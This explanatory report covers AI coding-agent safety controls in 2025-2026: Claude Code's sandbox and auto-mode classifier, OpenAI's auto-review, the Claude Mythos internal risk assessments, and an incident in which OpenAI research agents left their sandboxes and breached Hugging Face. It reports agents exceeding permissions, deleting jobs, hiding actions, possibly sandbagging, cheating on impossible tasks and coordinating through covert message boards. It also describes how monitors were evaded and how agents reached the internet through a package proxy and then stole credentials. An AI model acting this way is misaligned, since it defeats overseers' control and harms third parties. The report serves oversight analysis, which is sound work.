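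In October 2025 Anthropic added an operating-system sandbox to Claude Code, described in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). Inside it, Claude's commands can change files only in the project folder and connect only to approved servers. Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both limits. Without the network limit, an agent hijacked by a prompt injection could send out the user's login keys. Without the file limit, it could alter system files to escape the sandbox and then reach the network.

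The sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent because Claude can work inside these limits without asking. This figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevents.

An exercise in February 2026 gives better evidence of what a sandbox adds. A researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send the colleague's cloud login details to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Defences that check an action against the user's wishes could not detect the attack, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing connections would have stopped it.

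Yet the sandbox is optional, and in December 2026 Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* still listed it as off by default. When a user turns it on, the list of allowed domains starts empty, but commands can still read most of the computer, including files that hold login keys. The sandbox also covers only commands, so Claude's tools for editing files and fetching web pages run outside it, under separate permission rules. A user who accepts the defaults therefore gets a firmer boundary from Codex than from Claude Code.

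### Auto mode

In 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place. It started as a research preview, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* advised people to keep using it in isolated environments.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude can read files and edit the project without a check, since a programmer can undo those edits. The classifier reviews most other actions, including commands and web requests. It receives only the user's messages and Claude's tool calls. Anthropic removes Claude's own explanations so that Claude cannot persuade the classifier to approve something dangerous. It also removes tool results, where a prompt injection would usually be.

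The classifier first quickly flags any action that might be dangerous, then reasons about the flagged actions in a slower second pass. If it blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. The company also tested it on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The classifier missed 17 per cent of these, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. The classifier also missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

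The first pass alone would have missed only 6.6 per cent of the overeager actions but wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless ones. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but interpreted the user's request too broadly. One user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history on the server.

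Anthropic later gave the classifier more information, such as whether a project is public or private. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, tested it with artificial attacks before and after these changes. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Some of the attacks in the second round were new to Anthropic, so the improvement didn't come only from fixing known examples.

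### OpenAI's auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature, auto-review, in April 2026. It keeps the Codex sandbox and its limits, but sends the agent's requests to go beyond those limits to a second AI agent for review. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this changes who reviews the requests and doesn't give the agent new permissions.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), written by the feature's developers, illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. Under the older system, it would have interrupted someone 720 times.

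OpenAI's reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's classifier. It gets Codex's visible messages and the results of tool calls, but not Codex's hidden reasoning. This could help it determine, for example, whether a file the agent is about to delete belongs to the user. However, text from a malicious web page can also reach the reviewer as well as the agent. Anthropic's classifier did worse on overeager actions when Anthropic gave it the same kind of material.

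In OpenAI's tests, auto-review denied 90.3 per cent of artificial overeager actions and 99.3 per cent of artificial prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code or send data out. When the researchers included attacks that deleted or altered data, the denial rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2 per cent, although they considered most of the extra misses minor.

Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that red teamers misled the reviewer into approving commands it should have denied. They also acknowledge that it checks only requests to leave the sandbox, so it offers little protection against a model that hides its intentions or does harm inside the sandbox. OpenAI still trusted the reviewer enough that, by April, most of its staff's use of the Codex desktop app ran in this mode.

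Anthropic paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to compare Codex and Claude Code in July 2026. Three Claude models in auto mode each faced 720 prompt injection attempts, and none succeeded, whereas 5.83 per cent of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with auto-review. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded on average against the newest Claude models with no approval system, so most of the gap comes from the models themselves. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of auto-review after the test.

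### One job under each system

Suppose a developer asks an agent to correct how an app displays dates and then push the fix, meaning upload it to the shared copy of the project on GitHub. The fix requires a library, a package of ready-made code, that the project doesn't yet use. The agent therefore has to install code written by strangers as well as send out the developer's code.

| System | Installing the library | Pushing the fix |
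|---|---|---|
| Codex in the cloud, internet off | Fails unless the setup script installs it | Fails |
| Codex in the cloud, ready-made allowlist and GET-type requests only | Works | Fails, because a push uses a POST request |
| Codex on the user's computer, default settings | Codex asks the user | Codex asks the user |
| Codex on the user's computer, with auto-review | The second agent decides | The second agent decides |
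| Claude Code with approval prompts | Claude asks the user | Claude asks the user |
| Claude Code with prompts and the sandbox | The user must allow the download site | The user must allow GitHub |
| Claude Code in auto mode | The classifier decides, since its standing exception covers only libraries the project already lists | Works for the branch Claude is using, but not for the main branch |

By default, auto mode blocks pushes to a project's main branch, the version everyone shares, because these pushes skip review by colleagues. If the developer clearly asked for the new library, both AI reviewers would probably allow the installation, but neither can guarantee that the library is safe.

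The version of Claude Code that runs in Anthropic's cloud restricts Git pushes more tightly. Anthropic keeps the user's GitHub login outside the sandbox and sends every push through a separate program, which accepts only pushes to the branch set for that session. Allowing all of github.com would let the agent push to any project where it had a working login.

### Damage in ordinary use

Anthropic's incident log includes a case in which an employee asked Claude to "clean up old branches." Claude listed the branches on the shared server and deleted those whose names matched a pattern. Anthropic attributes this to a misread instruction, since the employee may have meant only the copies on their own computer. It does not say how much work was lost.

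Anthropic expects auto mode to block such a deletion because the request was vague and the action destructive. That is likely but not certain, given how often the classifier missed overeager actions. An allowlist might not have helped, because Git, the program that manages these branches, deletes a remote branch with a push. If the developer had allowed GitHub for ordinary pushes, the deletion would have gone through too. The cloud version's limit of one branch per session would have protected all the other branches, however Claude understood the request.

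Develeap's *Claude Code Sandboxing* retells a user's post about an incident that is less well documented but bears more directly on approval. The user asked Claude to organise packages in an old project and approved the cleanup command it suggested. The command deleted the user's entire home directory, including documents and stored passwords. A sandbox that confined changes to the project folder would have stopped the command despite the user's approval.

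### How much control approval prompts give

Users approved about 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts in Anthropic's earlier figures and 97 per cent in its figures from August 2026. Most requests are harmless, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. Even OpenAI's auto-review, which exists to catch dangerous requests, approves 99.1 per cent of the requests it receives. Judging whether people are really in control requires knowing what they do when a dangerous request appears among the harmless ones.

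Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the test. Partway through, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands and did no worse in longer sessions.

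Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, and the testers, who had no work of their own at stake, might well be more careful with their own projects. Even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half. The comparison also somewhat favors auto mode, because obviously dangerous commands are easier for it to classify than ambiguous instructions.

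The company's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

Many people were already skipping the approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Nearly half of command-line users had set up a standing approval for some commands, and most of those approvals were broad enough to let Claude run almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found similar standing approvals among OpenAI's own staff. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) summarises a survey of 203 people who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code,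 61 per cent still often approved some kind of action without close review.

People do exercise control in other ways. When Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for individual permission requests. Anthropic also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt Claude more often while it works. A plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes what the agent is trying to achieve, and users don't have to review one dozens of times a day. The evidence therefore counts against frequent prompts about single commands more than against human oversight in general.

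In response, Anthropic started new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in auto mode from 14 August 2026, unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. In October it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on those plans. The Claude Code tests are less informative about those apps because their users ask for different things and are often not programmers.

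Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice is easier to follow when approval prompts are rare, because someone who receives three prompts instead of 720 has more time to read each one. OpenAI has not reported whether people catch more of the dangerous requests when auto-review reduces the number of prompts they see.

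## Claude Mythos, 2026: access inside the company and for selected customers

Anthropic gives its leading models to its own staff before releasing them, as its *Risk Report* (February 2026) explains in its discussion of Claude Opus 4.6. The gap between staff and customer access became much wider with Claude Mythos Preview. By 7 April 2026, Anthropic's staff were using the model heavily, while only a small group of customers had access to it.

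### What the model could reach inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on that date, describes the model's access inside the company. Staff used Mythos Preview for research, model training, security and work on safeguards. It often worked as an autonomous agent, sometimes with access to the company's computing power, and staff occasionally gave it fairly sensitive access. It was not permitted to manage access controls, so it could not officially grant itself more permissions.

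Anthropic decided it could not rely on limited access alone, because the model had the opportunity to do most of what the company feared. The update considers whether a model might undermine safety research, hide back doors in code, corrupt later models' training data, copy its weights out of the company, or run unauthorised copies of itself on Anthropic's computers.

People reviewed code before it entered Anthropic's shared codebases, and a Claude model checked proposed changes for security flaws. For the most autonomous work, Anthropic used either a sandbox or a blocking classifier like the one in Claude Code's auto mode. It had not tested either control against the scenarios in the update, and it thought Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one. The model had already got around earlier versions of these controls to do harmless things.

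### The review before internal use

Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of the model's alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developer intends, before widening its use as an internal agent. The worst behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use, according to *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the security think tank IST. A day was too short to test the long tasks on networked systems that worried Anthropic. The company wrote in the model's system card that when it first deployed the model internally, "we were not aware of the level of risk that the model posed".

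When Mythos Preview met a technical obstacle, it occasionally ignored instructions or common sense to get past it, even if this could do damage. Twice it mistakenly deleted large numbers of jobs running on Anthropic's computers. In fewer than one output in 500,000, it was dishonest about such actions or tried to make them harder to notice.

Anthropic responded by adding training tasks that penalised the model for taking access it had not been given, destroying things to get around a problem, or doing more than the user had asked. All the severe incidents involved versions that predated the most effective training changes, but staff had used those versions extensively, and Anthropic had shared them with some outside pilot users. Internal use had become the most informative test of the model, and it took place on real systems.

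Anthropic said Mythos Preview was both its best-aligned model so far and probably the one that posed the greatest alignment risk. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, whose clients attempt more dangerous climbs because they trust the guide's skill. Because the model was reliable, staff had given it wider access and checked on it less often, so its rare failures could do more harm.

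### The test in which the model left its sandbox

In one test, a simulated user told an early version of Mythos Preview to try to escape from a secured sandbox and notify the researcher. The model gained broad internet access and messaged the researcher. It then posted details of its exploit on several public websites. Anthropic called this a "concerning and unasked-for effort to demonstrate its success", as quoted in the newsletter kenhuangus.

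The model was told to leave the sandbox, so its escape is evidence of skill, not disobedience. Its posting of the exploit is better evidence of how it behaves with access it has just gained. Publishing an exploit can help attackers, and the model seems to have treated proving its success as part of the task.

The test also suggests that a sandbox can't be relied on to contain a model this skilled. Anthropic acknowledged in the April update that it sometimes misconfigured its sandboxes in ways Mythos Preview could exploit. It was increasingly using the model itself to look for such weaknesses, which works only if the model reports what it finds.

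### What monitoring covered

Most of the monitoring happened after the model had acted. One monitor, based on Claude Opus 4.6, read the model's reasoning and replies for most internal users, and covered the most common agent harnesses in full. A second monitor, which also read the prompts, sampled a quarter of the steps in which the model acted through those harnesses. If steps are sampled independently, a session with ten such steps has a 94 per cent chance of being checked at least once. Outside those harnesses, the second monitor sampled only 0.2 per cent of the traffic that showed signs of tool use.

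Further automated filters discarded most of the warnings, and each week researchers read about 50 of the remaining sessions. The monitors had flagged both accidental job deletions, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the filters prioritized more serious dangers. The system did not cover most evaluations or reinforcement learning, which had its own monitors.

A staff member at METR, the organisation that tested GPT-4 agents in 2023, spent three weeks trying to evade the monitors. The table shows some of the results for the later version of the second monitor, alongside those from Anthropic's own tests.

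| What the monitor had to detect | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Attempts at a secret side task, with written reasoning | 97% |
| Secret side tasks that Mythos Preview completed in a private Anthropic test | 93% |
| Attack strategies that the METR tester devised with moderate effort | 7.5 out of 10 |
| Misconduct with a very long stretch of harmless work before and after it | 32% |
| The METR tester's best strategy | About 0% |

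Anthropic considered the long-record test less like its real system, which checks a session many times while it runs. The last row is more worrying because Anthropic knew of strategies that would defeat the monitor. It thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to find and use them, but acknowledged that its protection relied significantly on the model's ignorance of the gaps. That ignorance becomes less likely as models become more capable. Monitoring after the fact also cannot prevent irreversible harm, such as the theft of the model's weights.

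### The argument that internal access was low-risk

Anthropic made its first formal argument about this risk in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), written as practice for possible obligations under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3 of that policy has required such reports since February 2026.

| Date | Main models | Anthropic's rating of the risk from misaligned models |
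|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an internal "Model 2" | Low |

The February report claimed that experience with earlier models gave little reason to expect dangerous goals in Opus 4.6, and that tests had found none. It also claimed that the model was not capable enough to have fooled the tests, and was too limited in secret reasoning and long tasks to do much harm.

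By April Anthropic could no longer rely much on the model's general limits. Mythos Preview might be able to do everything the harmful scenarios required if nobody monitored it and it could fail and try again. The company therefore divided the problem in two:

risk = P(the model attempts harm) × P(the attempt succeeds, given that it is made)

Anthropic argued that an attempt was unlikely, citing its checks on training, its alignment tests and the record of internal use, and that an attempt would probably fail because of monitoring and security. Both arguments depend on the model being bad at keeping secrets. A model that could hide its intentions well might pass the alignment tests and also evade the monitors, so underestimating this ability would lead Anthropic to underestimate both the chance of an attempt and the chance that it would succeed.

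Anthropic used SHADE-Arena to test whether Mythos Preview could complete a harmful side task unnoticed while doing an ordinary one. When it reasoned at length, the model succeeded without being detected about 3.8 per cent of the time, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. It also failed to keep a password secret through long conversations. These results support the claim that it could not reliably deceive its overseers. However, the model could probably recognise such tests, and Anthropic could not rule out that it had deliberately done badly.

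A training error let the software that scored the model see its private reasoning in about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes. This adds to the doubt because the monitors rely partly on reading that reasoning, and a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts. Anthropic did not know how much the error had affected Mythos Preview.

To check its methods for testing alignment, Anthropic trained a model to put flaws into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same persistent memory file. The alignment audit missed this behaviour, but the monitors caught it. Anthropic concluded that a new tool or harness could bring out harmful behaviour that neither the audit nor earlier internal use had revealed.

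Anthropic also argued that a misaligned model would probably attack more than once, which would give the monitors several chances. Suppose a model has *n* good opportunities and independently takes each with probability 1/*n*, the rate most likely to produce a single attack. The chance of exactly one attack is then

(1 − 1/*n*)^(*n* − 1)

This is 44 per cent for three opportunities and approaches 37 per cent for many. As Anthropic says, the model would more likely than not attack either never or at least twice, but with many opportunities, "never" makes up more than half of that probability. Of the models that attacked, about 58 per cent would do so only once, and the share would be higher for models that attacked more rarely. The calculation therefore gives little assurance of a second chance to catch a model that attacks.

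Anthropic graded its reasons for thinking harm unlikely as weak or moderate in each scenario. For an unauthorised copy of the model running inside the company for a long time, it graded its monitoring as weak. The only reason it graded as moderate was that Mythos Preview probably had no inclination to use such a copy to cause harm. The low risk rating for this scenario therefore depended mostly on the model's character, which is the hardest part of the argument to verify.

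In August Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, highlights the change. Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims, the first of which is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Anthropic considered severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour very unlikely, but thought its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed.

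Controls can also fail because people don't apply them. Mowshowitz writes in the newsletter commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August disclosures included a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. At the end of August, Anthropic said it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

### The security work that began in April

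In early April, Anthropic's security team started a company-wide effort to strengthen the company's defences, which took priority over research and other work where necessary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that older methods of access control could not handle.

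Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. It reduced the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data, and required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating. It also tightened its sandboxes and recorded more of what happened on its machines.

Blocking outbound traffic protects against both a thief and a misbehaving model because it works even if nobody recognises bad intent. Anthropic had drawn the same lesson from its February exercise with Claude Code.

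Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security. Product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. The company did not publish the criteria or say how many accounts had lost access, so the effect of the work is harder to judge than its size. The timing is also awkward, because staff were already using Mythos Preview widely when the work began.

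In the same month, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about four weeks. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments in use, including tasks that a model could pass by cheating. This addressed a likely source of the reckless behaviour, because a model rewarded for getting around obstacles in training may do the same after training. Anthropic said its containment work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations.

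### Different safeguards for different customers

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public mainly because the model was skilled at hacking. Futurism quotes the company's announcement that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model for defensive security work, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

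Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later listed the delay among the safety decisions that had hurt the company commercially. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that the decisions on Amodei's list were expensive but thought that, in several cases, other considerations had forced Anthropic to make them. Limiting the release reduced the risk of misuse by outsiders but did not change the internal risks.

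In June 2026 Anthropic began offering one model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 for approved users and Claude Fable 5 for everyone else. Fable 5 had classifiers that detected hacking-related requests and passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, while Mythos 5 did far better on tests such as writing exploits.

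Anthropic kept this arrangement for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, both are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is generally available, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

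Applications give Anthropic a better basis for trusting customers than subscriptions gave OpenAI when it chose early users of plugins. But they don't show how the model will behave, and when Anthropic removes the hacking classifiers for a trusted organisation, it also removes a check that might stop the model from hacking on its own initiative. Without those safeguards, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a UK government test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At the end of August, nearly three months after the first Mythos 5 release, Anthropic was still developing safety practices for its Mythos customers.

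### METR's review in October

On 20 October METR published an outside assessment of the August argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

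METR had seen some of those limits in June, when it tested Mythos 5 before release on 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. A model with these weaknesses would also struggle to carry out a long, secret plan without making a mistake that someone noticed.

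This is a less durable reason for confidence than good safeguards would be, because developers are working to remove these weaknesses. METR's tasks were also too easy to establish an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do. If a later model can carry out long projects reliably, Anthropic will need stronger evidence about its monitoring and the model's intentions to justify the same internal access.

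Jurkovic and colleagues did not think the August report supplied that evidence. They called it "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In its March review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) had already questioned the alignment tests because models may recognise when they are being tested.

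METR's October review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR could not inspect the company's systems. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after receiving the company's comments. The criticism carries some weight because METR found the argument inadequate even on evidence that Anthropic had selected.

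Five days before METR published the review, Anthropic announced that it would give outside evaluators much closer access. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR staff would use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company would have no veto over their published risk analysis.

On 5 November, METR published results from a high-access assessment of a different danger, that AI could speed up AI research beyond what people can manage. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold for this danger.

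Anthropic could still redact confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, and it warned that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations. The November findings draw on far more evidence than the October review, but outsiders can check less of it.

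## OpenAI's research sandbox, 2026: the route to Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when some of them got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models' sandboxes had no direct internet access, but OpenAI had let the models contact an internal service for installing software, and that service could reach the internet.

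### Why the sandboxes could contact a package service

OpenAI ran each training or test session in its own container. Depending on the task, the agent might have a command line, a browser and a way to install software packages. OpenAI set the network rules separately. Some tasks allowed no internet access, while others allowed limited browsing through WebCache, an internal service that fetched web content under central controls.

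According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, containers got these packages from Artifactory, a package service from the software company JFrog that OpenAI hosted itself. Artifactory downloaded packages from the internet and passed them on, so the containers did not have to contact public sites themselves.

Providing packages through a single internal service seemed a fair balance between safety and usefulness. Without packages, agents would have failed many tasks for reasons unrelated to their skill. If every container had connected directly to the public registries, OpenAI would have had many more outside connections to control. The single service was also more reliable.

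The containers' isolation now depended on Artifactory's own security. If an agent could make Artifactory send a request to an address the agent chose, it would have indirect internet access, even though its container contacted only a permitted service. On 9 July OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to get online, and the agent then reached the internet through Artifactory.

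Artifactory also connected agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. Many containers used the same login, and an agent could write files to Artifactory that others could read. OpenAI says its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. They might well have been adequate for faulty programs or weaker models, but the purpose of the tests was to find out whether these models could find and exploit security flaws.

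### Warnings from May to early July

The first signs of trouble came from ordinary training tasks. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to get online through Artifactory and failed. Four days later, another agent that needed a missing protein database file left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this and added their own using only the shared login, which turned the service into a message board.

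By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly with information from the board. That day, agents with permission to browse through WebCache found six Hugging Face access keys that users had accidentally made public. They used the keys to create a Hugging Face repository and set up a relay there for further web requests. This activity shows that agents could use WebCache to change content on outside sites as well as read it. OpenAI found no evidence that the activity led to the July break-in.

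Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not explain what the team did with this information. It says that the leaders who handled the July security incident did not know about the board or its importance.

On 26 June, agents in a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the test and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

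OpenAI has not published their reasons. Signs of hacking are normal during a hacking test, which may have made the alert seem less serious. But the agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which was outside their task. The staff had the information they needed to see this, so better detection alone would not have been enough.

The agents kept control of Artifactory for another week and sent it so much traffic that it failed on 4 July. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, found the administrator-level break-in and took the service offline. It then rebuilt Artifactory, removed the shared login from new research jobs, blocked the known flaw and reported it to JFrog. The rebuild erased the message board. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July.

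These repairs closed the routes OpenAI knew about, but containers could still contact a service with internet access. Erasing the board also did not change the models. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the later attack while agents were using the board and getting online through Artifactory, so the model may already have learned to look for both. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

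### The break-in at Hugging Face

Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service. Later that day they created new message boards, including one where they wrote messages as folder names. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had used the main board by 13 July. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

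About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that it never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to customers. This second group ran without the classifiers that normally block hacking.

On 9 July the agents took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a more flexible connection to the internet. The next day, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face user keys in a public dataset and posted them on the board.

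Early on 11 July, an agent used a specially prepared dataset to make a Hugging Face server reveal its passwords and keys. That afternoon, another agent ran commands on one of the company's servers. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from controlling one server process to having administrator access across several groups of machines. By 13 July, they had run code on 41 of the programs that process datasets, collected login details for cloud and messaging accounts, and downloaded four private code repositories.

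Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the break-in three days later, without knowing that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

OpenAI detected the activity on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began. The alert was about an attack on OpenAI's own systems, where agents had gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had saved, which connected the two cases. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day and reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

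### Impossible tasks and what training rewarded

In an ExploitGym task, the agent receives a program with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible to solve as intended. That is more than the percentage of tasks that nobody had solved. One possible explanation is that OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so an agent that got the flag some other way would also have counted as a success.

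OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board when it let them reason for longer. It had given some of them far more time to reason than its products allow, to measure the most they could do. An agent could use the extra time to solve a hard task, but if the task was impossible, the agent could only keep failing, give up or cheat.

The research model's training had made cheating more likely. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular "updated" time on a local copy of a social media site, but the site had no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time. It received a reward for completing the task, which would have encouraged it to do similar things again.

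OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that this kind of infrastructure probing became more common as training went on. Unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant overall, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this grew out of legitimate training in which agents worked together through an approved tool. It hasn't shown how much each part of the training contributed.

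OpenAI describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" that arose from impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Each of these was likely to recur, even if the combination may have been unusual. OpenAI says it is difficult to make sure that every training task can be solved as intended, and agents working on unrelated tasks had already gone online without permission in May.

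In September, OpenAI announced that it had notified dozens of third parties about misconduct by its models during training and testing, which makes the Hugging Face attack look less isolated. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) lists cases in which agents got around access controls, used exposed login details or posted unwanted material on other people's sites. Some agents also sent training and evaluation data to outside services. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the Hugging Face attack as the most severe it has found.

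### The safeguards that were switched off

OpenAI turned off its hacking classifiers, as evaluators often do to measure a model's full ability. The test also ran without the instructions and auto-review that customers' agents have in Codex. Measuring full ability is a weaker reason for leaving these out, because an instruction to stay within the assigned task, for example, need not prevent a model from showing its hacking skill on that task.

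OpenAI also did not use chain-of-thought monitoring on these evaluations, although it did on many of its main reinforcement learning runs and most internal use of coding agents, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

After the incident, OpenAI tested what the missing safeguards might have done:

- With the instructions and harness from its products, a model's tendency to attack surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold.
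- Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each attempt that OpenAI tested.
- The monitoring system in use by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

The first result is encouraging, but even a hundredfold reduction might not have prevented the attack. If it had applied equally to the 1,200 agents on the board, about 12 would still have joined. A few agents made the most important discoveries and shared them with the others, so a small group could still have done serious damage. But a smaller group would have made fewer attempts and might never have found a way in.

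The monitoring result is weaker evidence because OpenAI had improved the system after studying this incident, so it does not show that its early July monitors would have caught the attack. Someone would also have had to act on an alert, and on 27 June the people who received one let the run continue.

### What METR and Redwood found

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full reasoning, and the contents of the main message board. Their account agrees with OpenAI's on the sequence of events, the importance of impossible tasks and the agents' cooperation. It differs on why the agents attacked Hugging Face and whether they managed to alter their own records.

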